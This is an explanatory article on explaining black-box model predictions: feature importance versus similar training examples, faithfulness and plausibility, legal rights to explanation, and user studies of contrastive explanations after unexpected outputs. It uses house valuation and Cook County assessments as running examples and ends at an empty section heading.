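# Explaining black-box predictions with similar training examples and feature importance, and what users expect of such explanations

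## Black-box predictions and two ways to explain them

A black-box model turns inputs into predictions in a way its users cannot follow. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), this can be because the function is too complicated for any person to comprehend or because a company keeps it proprietary. Such models already inform decisions in medicine, lending and criminal justice, and the people affected often want to know the reason for a prediction about them. Two common kinds of explanation are feature importance, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the prediction, and example-based explanation, which shows cases from the model's training data that relate to the one being predicted.

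### A model that values houses

House prices are a convenient example because most people have some sense of why one house costs more than another. In *LEAFAGE*, Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018) trained a model on house sales from Ames, Iowa. The model takes five inputs, called features, for each house: living area, year of construction, overall quality on a ten-point scale, number of bathrooms and number of bedrooms. It then predicts whether the house's value is high or low.

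A learning algorithm, rather than a person, derived the rule that leads from the features to the label, using past sales. Each past sale is a training example, which consists of a house's features and its correct label. The algorithm measures error with the loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs on the training examples move away from the correct labels. Training adjusts the model until the loss is low.

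If the model uses only two features, each house is a point on a plot with living area on the horizontal axis and age on the vertical. The model computes a score for each point and labels it "high" if the score passes a threshold. The decision boundary is the line where the label changes. If that line is vertical, only living area affects the label. Real boundaries tend to curve, so age might matter for mid-sized houses but not for very large ones. The gradient at a point is a list of slopes, one for each feature, that shows how fast the score rises or falls when that feature changes by a tiny amount.

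A working model of this sort sets the starting point for tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The Cook County Assessor's Office builds it with LightGBM, software that grows many decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests (is the living area below 1,224.5 square feet?) that ends in a leaf holding a dollar value. In the office's worked example, again with Ames data, a 1,629-square-foot house built in 1997 lands in a leaf worth $184,306. A second tree adds $3,322, and each further tree adds or subtracts a little more. Two trees are easy to follow but a large set is not, which makes the model a black box even though its code and documentation are public. The office notes in *Does Location Really Matter?* (2025) that reading them takes a sophisticated understanding of data science.

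Rudin would instead build a simpler model. Rudin argues that, on data with meaningful features, short rule lists and other sparse models often predict about as well as complicated ones and need no separate explanation. In the county's case, however, Jardine (2024), speaking as the office's chief data officer in *Measuring Impact*, reported that trees performed better than a linear model. That comparison does not settle the dispute, because a linear model is only one of the simple models Rudin has in mind, but it shows why an institution with good intentions and public code can still end up with predictions that need explaining.

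### One prediction or the whole model

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its inputs, while a local explanation covers one prediction. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) assigns global methods mainly to developers and validators, who care about general behaviour, and local methods to the people who operate a system or are subject to its decisions. For example, a homeowner who disputes an assessment is subject to the system's decision and has little use for an explanation that covers every house in the county.

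Another reason to work locally is technical. A boundary that winds across the whole sketch may be almost straight near one house, and a straight line is easy to describe. Adhikari and colleagues build their method on this assumption, but it can fail. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier mathematical work showing that local feature scores are informative only about sufficiently simple models. They add that the recipient of an explanation cannot tell from it whether the model is simple enough.

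### Two explanations of one house

One of the Ames houses has 184 square metres of living area, was built in 1989, scores 7 for quality and has two bathrooms and three bedrooms. The model labels it "high". A feature-importance explanation of this label is a bar chart with one bar for each of the five features. If the living-area bar is the longest, it means that living area counted most.

The example-based explanation of the same prediction is a pair of tables of similar sold houses. One lists the five most similar houses in the training data with the label "high", and the other lists the five most similar with the label "low". Readers have to compare the houses themselves. In this case, they can notice that the similar low-value houses have smaller living areas than the similar high-value ones.

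Each display leaves out something that the other supplies. A bar doesn't show how small the house would have to be for its label to change. The tables list actual sizes and ages, but when two houses differ in four features, they don't show which difference mattered. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, describe examples as intuitive for people without technical training, but add that examples too different from the case cannot faithfully represent how the model would treat it.

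Cook County has tried both on owners' homes. Jardine shows a table of feature scores for one house, computed with Shapley values (a method borrowed from game theory). Its building area of 1,197 square feet has a score of −$49,459, the largest in the table. Its construction date of 1915 scores −$10,213, and its elementary school district +$26,172. The scores divide up the difference between this prediction and a baseline, the method's starting value, so nobody can interpret them without knowing the baseline. The figure for building area is neither a penalty nor the price of an extension, though an owner might well read it as either. Jardine found the scores confusing. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method for scoring features relies on assumptions of this kind.

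The office therefore chose to lead with examples. Its *Home Value Report* gives each owner the five most significant sales behind the model's estimate, along with the model's data about the home. The page carries a disclaimer that human analysts review the estimate and may change it. The report therefore explains the model's output but not the final assessment, let alone why the market pays more for one street than another. The same limit applies to explanations generally.

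### What a user behind an interface can compute

The explanations a person can produce depend on their access to the model and its training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four levels of access. Black-box access lets a person design inputs, submit them and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access covers the whole model, including its gradients. Outside-the-box access covers material about how the model was developed, including its training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead counts training data as part of white-box access.

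| What someone wants to do | What it takes | Possible through a query interface alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Change a feature and watch the prediction | Queries | Yes |
| Compute the gradient of the score | The model's internals | No |
| Find similar training examples | The training data, and usually queries | Only if the data are public |
| Estimate what removing a training example would do | The training data, plus gradients or retraining | No |

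An ordinary user can therefore estimate feature importance. Someone with only a web form for the house model could enter the same house with 150 square metres instead of 184, then with one bathroom instead of two, and record whether the label changes. Methods that use this idea are called perturbation-based, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's outputs, is among the best known. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, offers four perturbation-based methods and six that need gradients. The two families are closely related, since a gradient measures how the output responds to a very small perturbation. According to Poché and colleagues, an explanation typically takes 10 to 100 runs of the model, or 5 to 20 gradient computations.

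That cost is trivial for a house model, but less so for a large language model whose provider charges by the query. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) observe that outsiders can reach most high-performing language models only through closed interfaces, which rules out using gradients, and they call perturbation prohibitive for generated text. They instead train a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, on a collection of the original's past answers. Once trained, their tool scores the sentences of a prompt without querying the original again.

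Casper and colleagues are sceptical of how much queries can reveal. They argue that explanations obtained by changing inputs are often misleading and can fail to identify which features caused the output.

Explaining a prediction with similar examples requires access to the training data. Adhikari and colleagues' method does not use the model's internals, but it searches the training set and gets the model's label for every house in it. An outsider can do this only if the developer has published the data. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that finds training documents similar to a language model's output, which is possible because the model, OLMo, has a searchable training corpus, Dolma. In most commercial settings, the provider has to supply the examples, as Cook County does, and the user has to trust the selection. Showing that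 a training example is similar is also a weaker claim than showing that it influenced the prediction, meaning that the prediction would change if the example were removed from the training set.

Users of a language model can also ask it for its reasons. Rezaee and colleagues warn that the reply comes from the same process the user is trying to check. It may be a convincing explanation with no connection to what produced the answer.

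### Faithful, plausible, useful

That warning depends on distinguishing three properties of an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually does, plausible if it looks right to a person, and useful if it helps someone do a task better. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping these properties separate, having found that research papers often conflated faithfulness with plausibility.

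An explanation can have one of these properties and lack another. A printout of every tree in the Cook County model would be perfectly faithful but useless to a homeowner. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to explain a prediction. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights didn't show how the model worked. An improvement in users' decisions is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

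The most worrying explanations are plausible but unfaithful, and Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately produced some in *How do I fool you?*. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students favored including earlier jail terms and missed court dates and leaving out race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two features, and wrote short lists of if-then rules to explain it. These were global explanations, but local ones can also be plausible and unfaithful.

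In the second phase, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
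| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each condition had about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but a gap between 9% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

Rules that never mention race can agree 98.2% of the time with a model that depends on it, because other features in the data carry much of the same information. Suppose that in some town every house above 150 square metres has two bathrooms and every smaller house has one. A model that uses only living area and an explanation that mentions only bathrooms will then agree on every house in town. They will disagree once someone builds a large house with a single bathroom. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove more generally that an explanation can agree perfectly with a model while relying on an entirely different feature.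 This agreement is called fidelity, and it is commonly used as a proxy for faithfulness when the explanation is itself a small model. Fidelity can therefore be close to perfect even when the explanation leaves out the one fact its readers cared about.

An explanation can also err the other way, by suggesting that a model depends on a feature it does not use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well make no use of race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders could not check because the tool is secret. Lakkaraju and Bastani's case is clearer because they wrote their "black box" as readable rules and could see which features it used.

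Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg note that if people could recognise a faithful explanation on sight, they would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. Training a model to give more plausible explanations does not guarantee faithfulness either. In the controlled experiments of *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), training methods that made explanations more plausible improved their fidelity less consistently, and one method lowered fidelity while making models more robust.

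Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and the practical question is how often and for which ones. This has proved difficult to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines measures of faithfulness and finds that they disagree, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation is rated more faithful.

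## Who asks for an explanation and what they need it for

Whether an explanation is useful depends on what its reader has to do next. Three people might ask about the label the house model gave one house. A developer at the assessor's office wants to know whether the label is wrong and, if so, why. An analyst who reviews the model's estimates has to decide whether to accept this one. The owner, who faces a higher tax bill, wants to contest the valuation or change it.

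The developer needs an explanation that helps fix the problem. Suppose a clerk recorded the living area of some past sales in square feet instead of square metres, so that modest houses look enormous in the training data. The model may then label a house that really is enormous as "low". Feature scores would show that living area pushed the label towards "low", which is odd enough that the developer would know to check the living area data. Similar training examples could include the misrecorded sales themselves, which the developer could then correct.

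The analyst needs to recognise when the model is wrong. Feature scores let the analyst compare the apparent basis for a prediction with their own knowledge of the area, while similar sales show what buyers paid. The two kinds of explanation also serve different needs in medicine. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, reviewed 43 papers on AI interfaces for health professionals and interviewed 12 clinicians. In the designs they reviewed, feature scores serve clinicians who want to know which measurements lay behind a prediction or to confirm their own judgement, and past cases serve those who want real patients as evidence. One system for reading chest X-rays shows contrasting images because physicians said they often decide by comparing normal and abnormal ones. Four of the 12 clinicians warned that a badly chosen comparison group could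 introduce bias. Much of this material records what designers and clinicians thought would help, which is weaker evidence than the experiments on actual decisions covered in a later section.

The owner needs different information to contest a valuation than to change it. To contest it, the owner has to find a fault, such as a recorded bathroom that does not exist or a nearly identical house with a lower value. Feature scores help the owner find the wrong bathroom count if they appear beside the recorded data, and similar houses help the owner find unequal treatment. To change the valuation, the owner needs a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have changed the output, and the change must be one the owner can make. The owner cannot act on "The label would be 'low' if the house dated from 1950", but this explanation matters a great deal if the house does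 date from 1950 and the record is wrong.

### A catalogue of users' questions

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) treat an explanation as an answer to a question and set out to collect such questions. They started with the available methods rather than with users, using surveys of the technical literature to list the kinds of explanation that algorithms could produce. They matched each kind to the questions it could answer, then added questions about a model's data, output and performance, which gave nine categories in all.

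The table applies their categories to the house model. Some of the methods answer a question only in certain cases.

| Category | Question about the house | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why is this house "high"? | Feature scores; similar houses with the same label |
| Why not | Why is it not "low"? | Similar houses with the other label; a counterfactual explanation |
| What if | What if it had one bathroom? | Changing the feature and watching the prediction |
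| How to be that | What would make it "low"? | A counterfactual explanation; similar houses with the other label |
| How to still be this | How much could change before it stopped being "high"? | Similar houses with the same label; a display of how the prediction moves with a feature |
| How | How does the model value houses in general? | Global explanations |
| Input | Which sales did it learn from? | A description of the data |
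| Output | What does "high" mean, and what should I do with it? | A description of the output and its use |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Test results |

Liao and colleagues used this list in 45- to 60-minute interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM, most of whom worked on tools for analysis or decision support. The designers chose a product whose users they knew well, listed the questions those users asked, and went through the categories on cards. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Of the other 46, Liao and colleagues set aside 22 that were specific to one product. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system changes over time, why it uses a certain feature, what a term means and what happened to other users.

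Feature scores can raise some of these unanswered questions. An owner who sees a long bar for bathrooms may well ask why bathrooms count for so much, and the chart does not show why. Users also wanted to know the training data's sample size, possible biases and missing groups, but five similar houses are too small a part of the data to show any of these. The most common questions about output were about how best to use it, and neither kind of explanation helps with those.

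"Why" and "why not" came up for every product, and designers often ranked them highest. Users tended to ask them after a surprising result. The next section covers experiments on expected and unexpected outputs. Designers complained that the available methods explained "why" but not "why not". One, who worked on a sales inventory tool, described LIME attributing a poor sales forecast to a boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would have done better. Another said that highlighting keywords in a text could not explain why the model had made an error. Examples have an advantage here if the display includes cases with the other label, as the pair of tables for the Ames house does.

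The interviews yielded only three "what if" or "how to be" questions. This is weak evidence that users don't need counterfactual explanations, because few commercial products offered them and people seldom ask for a feature they have never seen. Liao and colleagues also heard the questions from designers at one company rather than from users. The catalogue is therefore a better guide to the range of questions than to how often people ask them.

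The follow-up by Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, argues against assigning a method to each role, such as scores to developers, cases to professionals and counterfactuals to the public, because roles are too coarse. The same person may ask about the data when first deciding whether to use a system, and ask "why" months later when a result looks wrong. Liao and colleagues therefore propose that designers gather questions from the users of the particular product before choosing a method. One designer in the 2020 interviews gave a good reason to start with users' questions. A supply-chain manager who learns that a delivery will be late needs to know whether the cause is the weather, which nobody can change, or something that a quick phone call would fix.

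### What developers and end users want from training data

Two linked studies focused on training data attribution, which explains a prediction by finding the training examples that influenced it. For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) recruited ten people through their own contacts and interviewed them between June and September 2023. Six built models and four used them, in fields such as health care, human resources and autonomous driving. None had heard of training data attribution, so their opinions concern an idea the interviewer had just described.

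The developers liked the idea of using training examples as explanations. They mostly used standard model designs and spent their effort on the data, where they also found the causes of most failures: wrong labels, missing values, mismatched formats and outdated records. They differed on which training examples they wanted to see. Some wanted mislabelled or unusual ones, and others wanted examples close to the model's decision boundary or far from it. Two developers also wanted explanations to help them present a model to the business side or win over customers, and a plausible explanation can serve that purpose even if it isn't faithful to the model.

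None of the four end users started from the data. Their main difficulty was knowing when to trust the system, and those who used chatbots wanted examples that would help them ask better questions. A doctor who worked with radiology images was curious about the training data but called looking into it a luxury that takes time. The doctor thought similar cases could be of some use in judging how far to trust a prediction, but considered any back-and-forth with the system "absolutely unrealistic". The heatmaps the doctor had used, which are feature scores laid over an image, also did not answer the "why not" question. They highlighted the lower lungs and gave the diagnosis of a collapsed lung area, but did not show why it was not fluid around the lung, another possible diagnosis.

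One developer doubted that any single example in a large dataset would be informative and preferred to see relevant data at the "collection level". Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) tested that preference in a survey of 31 people with experience of developing models, reported in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*. The paper also reports the same ten interviews, so only the survey is new evidence, and the survey did not include end users.

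Each participant worked through two imaginary debugging jobs, one on an app that identifies birds and one on an app that scores credit applicants. They saw a case that the model had got wrong, alongside training examples that a mock-up tool presented as relevant to the error. They could adjust three settings and submitted the combination they found most useful:

- what "relevant" meant, namely the effect of removing an example, changing its label or giving it ten times the weight;
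- how the tool measured the effect, either by the loss or by the probability of the correct or the predicted class;
- how many examples to show, from one to ten.

Participants chose ten examples in 64% of the submissions, and nobody chose one or two. The preference for ten was statistically significant and held for both images and tables. Participants said that a group gave them an overview of the error and let them test a hunch about its cause, though some wanted the group to be small enough to manage. The survey supports showing groups rather than single examples. It doesn't establish the best size, because ten was the most the tool could show.

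Participants showed no significant preference in the other two settings. They chose removal and extra weight a little under 40% of the time each, and label changes 23% of the time. Their written answers suggest that they chose according to what they thought had gone wrong. Someone who suspects that the data contain too few birds of one species wants to add examples, so learning the effect of removing one helps little. No participant in either job chose the change in loss after removing a single example, which is the quantity that most research on training data attribution tries to estimate.

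Participants also wanted the scores to be reliable in two senses. Before deleting or relabeling data, a developer needs to know that the examples really contributed to the error. This is hard to guarantee because, as one interviewee had pointed out, training the same model twice on the same data can give different results. The developer also needs to know what else the repair will change, since fixing one prediction can alter many others, and an attribution score for a single prediction does not cover those side effects. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their samples were small and that participants did the debugging in a mock-up, not in their real work.

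### What the law requires

People affected by a decision sometimes have a legal right to an explanation. The EU's highest court ruled on this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit standing too weak. Dun & Bradstreet disclosed a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court had already found this inadequate because the customer could not tell how the score had been produced. The disclosed information even suggested that the customer's credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment the operator had used.

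The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles a person in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of the explanation is to let the person contest the decision. It must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is sufficient.

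A bare list of features falls short of this standard. "Equal weighting" is equivalent to a bar chart with bars of the same length, and it gave the customer nothing to dispute. A list showing each recorded value beside its score would be more useful, provided the scores are faithful and the reader can understand them. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that matches the model's outputs but cites other reasons. The Court also indicated that it could be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

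Similar cases would mainly help the customer check that scores were consistent. An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that Dun & Bradstreet also disclose the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's. The customer could then have looked for inconsistencies that an explanation of a single score would not reveal. But readers have to guess the principle behind a set of cases, and in credit scoring the cases are other people's personal data. If a company objects on that ground or claims a trade secret, the Court requires it to give the material to the authority or court, which then decides what the person may see.

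This GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part, as the compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. People significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. A feature list could supply some of the main elements, but similar cases alone would not, and neither would show how much weight the human decision-maker gave to the model's output.

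Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in Article 113 of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the duties for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86. The right may still have little effect for some time, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, the exemption covers almost every credit-scoring system that European lenders use today.

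## Finding out which outcome the user expected

An owner who asks why the model labelled their house "high" probably expected a different label, and a good answer depends on which one. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. It concludes that people who ask why an event happened are asking why it happened instead of some other event. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened the fact, and the alternative the person expected or has in mind the foil. In this example, the fact is the label "high" and the foil could be "low". A contrastive explanation says why the fact occurred instead of the foil.

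People often leave the foil unsaid. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The person asking may wonder why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open the door for her. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either. People are good at working out the foil from language and tone, but a program that receives only the word "why" lacks those cues.

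Miller's argument rests partly on evidence that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected. The foil is then the event they expected instead. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers whose work Miller reviews, don't accept that every why-question has a foil. They hold that people also ask "plain fact" questions out of curiosity, and that answering these requires an unbroken account of the causes.

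### One house, three foils

Van Bouwel and Weber also distinguish three kinds of contrast: between two properties of one object, between two objects, and between two times. A user could draw all three for the Ames house with 184 square metres of living area and a quality score of 7. The neighbour and the earlier label in this table are invented.

| The owner's question | The foil | An answer that fits |
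|---|---|---|
| Why is my house "high" and not "low"? | The other label | It has more living area than similar houses labelled "low" |
| Why is mine "high" when my neighbour's is "low"? | The neighbour's result | Both houses have 184 square metres, but the neighbour's scores only 5 for quality |
| Why is it "high" now when it was "low" last year? | Last year's result | The record now lists a second bathroom |

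Living area answers the first owner's question but not the second's, because the neighbour's house has the same living area. A single bar chart of feature scores cannot answer all three owners' questions, because it measures every feature against one baseline, a foil that the owners did not choose.

Knowing the foil can also make an explanation shorter. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", the program only has to mention the six legs, since spiders have eight. A full explanation of "beetle" would also have to cover the eyes, wings and lack of a stinger. Explaining each label separately would not make the explanation shorter. Miller complains that most existing work on contrastive questions did not isolate the difference between the two cases. Two complete bar charts, one for "high"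 and one for "low", would also leave the owner to find the difference.

### What people want after a surprise

If people treat AI systems as they treat each other, a system should give a plain explanation of an expected output and a contrastive explanation of an unexpected one. Riveiro and Thill (2021) tested this with 181 participants in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*. They showed each participant the outputs of a text classifier, a model that assigns texts to classes, with an explanation of each output. Factual explanations gave the reason the classifier chose a class, and what Riveiro and Thill call counterfactual explanations gave the reason it chose that class instead of another. The second kind answers a contrastive question and need not describe a change to the input, as a counterfactual would. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) note in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate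 Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that people often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations, and that the distinction is less clear when a model has only two possible outputs.

The results supported half of the hypothesis, that factual explanations are appropriate when the output matches what participants expected. When it did not match, neither factual nor contrastive explanations were appropriate, though the contrastive ones seemed to contain some of the necessary elements. Riveiro and Thill conclude that a system needs to infer the user's expectation to know when a factual explanation will do, but that knowing the expectation is not enough to produce a good explanation of an unexpected output. They found this somewhat surprising, given the social science.

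The study seems to have treated "unexpected" and "wrong" as the same thing. Riveiro's *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (2024), a set of slides on this research, states the hypotheses in terms of correct and incorrect predictions, assuming that users expect correct ones. But a correct prediction can also be surprising. An owner surprised by a correct "high" label needs to learn what they overlooked. Someone who can see that the classifier made a mistake may want to know what went wrong inside it, and a contrastive explanation doesn't tell them that because it only gives reasons for preferring the wrong class to the right one. The poor result for contrastive explanations may therefore apply to errors more than to surprises in general.

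In the follow-up study, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) presented scenarios with a text classifier and asked participants which explanation they would prefer in each. One group answered a multiple-choice questionnaire, and a second group, of 55 people, answered in their own words. When the output matched expectations, most participants wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted a factual one. This is compatible with the 2021 result, because participants in that study received explanations whether or not they wanted them.

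For unexpected outputs, the answers depended on how Riveiro and Thill asked the question. The multiple-choice group showed less agreement than it had for expected outputs, while the free-text answers slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system's internal workings led to the output. A multiple-choice questionnaire can offer only the kinds of explanation its designers thought of, so the free-text answers may be closer to what people would ask for unprompted, though they take more interpretation. Riveiro and Thill suggest that such differences in set-up may explain some of the disagreement in the wider literature.

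Riveiro now leads a project on fitting explanations to users' expectations. Its page, Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations*, says earlier studies demonstrated that people want an unexpected output explained in relation to what they expected, and not only through the system's internal mechanisms. This overstates what the two studies found. In the first, explanations that related the output to users' expectations were not good enough, and in the second, the free-text group leaned towards internal mechanisms.

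### When the contrast helps

A study that recorded what each participant expected gives stronger support for contrastive explanations. *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) used one decision tree for deciding whether a childcare centre should accept a child and another for predicting whether a telecom customer will leave. The study had 83 valid responses, about half for each tree. Participants read a case and guessed the outcome, then saw the tree's prediction with two explanations side by side.

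The basic explanation listed the tests the case had passed through in the tree. The contrastive one added an expectation a reasonable person might have formed from the data. In one case, the tree gave a child priority even though the family had good childcare. The explanation stated that although 54% of children with good childcare go on the waiting list and only 11% get priority, priority is almost certain for such children if their health is average and their parents' employment is challenging.

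Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for the contrastive explanation, then the basic one.

| Rating | Guess matched the prediction | Guess did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare: helped me understand the reasoning | 3.61 / 3.20 | 3.61 / 2.66 |
| Childcare: willing to act on the prediction | 3.64 / 3.41 | 3.40 / 2.87 |
| Telecom: helped me understand the reasoning | 3.45 / 3.35 (not significant) | 3.62 / 3.25 (not significant) |
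| Telecom: willing to act on the prediction | 3.14 / 3.17 (not significant) | 3.25 / 2.83 |

The contrastive explanation had its largest advantage when participants had guessed a different outcome from the one predicted. In the childcare case, they rated it the same for understanding whether or not they had guessed correctly, but rated the basic explanation lower when they had guessed wrong. Participants who had guessed the childcare outcome correctly, and only those, also thought the contrastive explanation contained more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory material than the basic one, since someone who already expects the child to get priority has little use for a paragraph about the waiting list.

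Contrastive explanations averaged about 60 words and basic ones 29, so some of the advantage may come from length. Maruf and colleagues reply that participants did not favour every type of longer explanation. The contrastive explanations also addressed a plausible expectation calculated from the data, rather than the participant's own guess. A person who expected the centre to reject the child would still have read about the waiting list, and the "did not match" group included people who couldn't decide. The study therefore shows the value of addressing an outcome that users are likely to expect, but not whether addressing the one each person actually expected would work better or worse.

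In a dating-site experiment, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead varied the amount of explanation. *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* reports that they assigned 227 people to nine conditions, about 25 to each. According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, the participants were single people in the United States who answered questions on a fictitious site. The site told them it normally produced five "Top Picks", then showed them two, five or ten. Participants received a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a concise one or none.

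Detailed explanations raised trust and perceived understanding when the site showed more or fewer matches than it had promised, while concise ones worked better when it showed the promised five. According to Penn State's account, however, it was a simple explanation that raised trust when the site showed ten. In both accounts, people who got only two matches needed more detail, though they may not have wanted every detail. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an earlier result in which moderately detailed explanations raised trust when people's expectations had been violated and had little effect otherwise.

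### Whether the results conflict

The experiments measured different things, which accounts for most of the apparent conflict.

| Study | How it set or recorded the expectation | What it measured | Expected output | Unexpected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riveiro and Thill, 2021 | Assumed that people expect correct outputs | Understanding, satisfaction and related measures | Factual explanations suited | Neither kind suited |
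| Riveiro and Thill, 2022 | Described scenarios | Preference | Most wanted none | Little agreement |
| Maruf and colleagues | Asked for a guess first | Ratings and preference | Contrastive ahead in one dataset | Contrastive preferred in both |
| Sun and colleagues | Promised five matches | Trust and perceived understanding | Concise worked better | Detailed worked better |

In most of the studies, a short explanation, or none, was enough when the output was what the user expected. The exception is the childcare data, where participants preferred the longer text even when they had guessed the output correctly. But they had to compare two explanations, and many might have skipped both if they had been allowed to.

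For unexpected outputs, Riveiro and Thill's first study found that contrastive explanations were not good enough, while Maruf and colleagues found that they were better than basic ones. Both findings can be true, since an average rating of 3.61 out of 5 is better than 2.66 but not especially good. Maruf and colleagues also kept the basic explanation and added the contrast to it, which may have supplied something that Riveiro and Thill's contrastive explanations lacked. The dating-site experiment is not evidence for or against either result, because it compared amounts of detail and did not test whether explaining "why two and not five?" works better than describing the algorithm.

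Even within one experiment, the explanations that lead to more trust are not always the ones people prefer. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs and goals. He analysed 104 responses from people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation of each action, a contrastive one or none. The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full-explanation group, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. When all participants later compared the explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two of the six scenarios and the full one in two others.

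Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who received no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received a full one. Higher trust isn't always desirable, since a system may deserve less of it. Almost all the measures in these experiments are self-reports, which don't show whether people could predict what the model would do next.

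### Asking the user

The simplest way to learn the foil, the outcome the user expected, is to ask the user. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that a system can then leave out information about alternatives the user never considered. However, the user may raise a new foil after each answer, so one explanation may take several rounds of questions.

A second experiment by Maruf and colleagues suggests that people will tolerate only a few rounds of questions. In it, 89 participants imagined being a patient for whom a decision tree had predicted a high or low risk of heart disease. They chose from a menu of six follow-up questions and had to ask at least three, but asked a fourth in only 5% of cases, perhaps because some had learned enough and others had tired of asking. For two of the three goals that participants were given, the top-ranked question was which changes would lead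 to the other prediction. That question ranked second for the remaining goal, keeping the same prediction. Designers at IBM had seldom reported such "how to be that" questions from users, so a menu may prompt people to ask questions they would not think of themselves.

Users can also name a foil that the model cannot produce. In Miller's imagined dialogue, a person asks why the program did not label an eight-legged animal an octopus, and the only possible reply is that it classifies only arthropods. The same problem arises when an owner asks why the house isn't worth $250,000 and the model can only output "high" or "low".

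### Using a first guess, or predicting one

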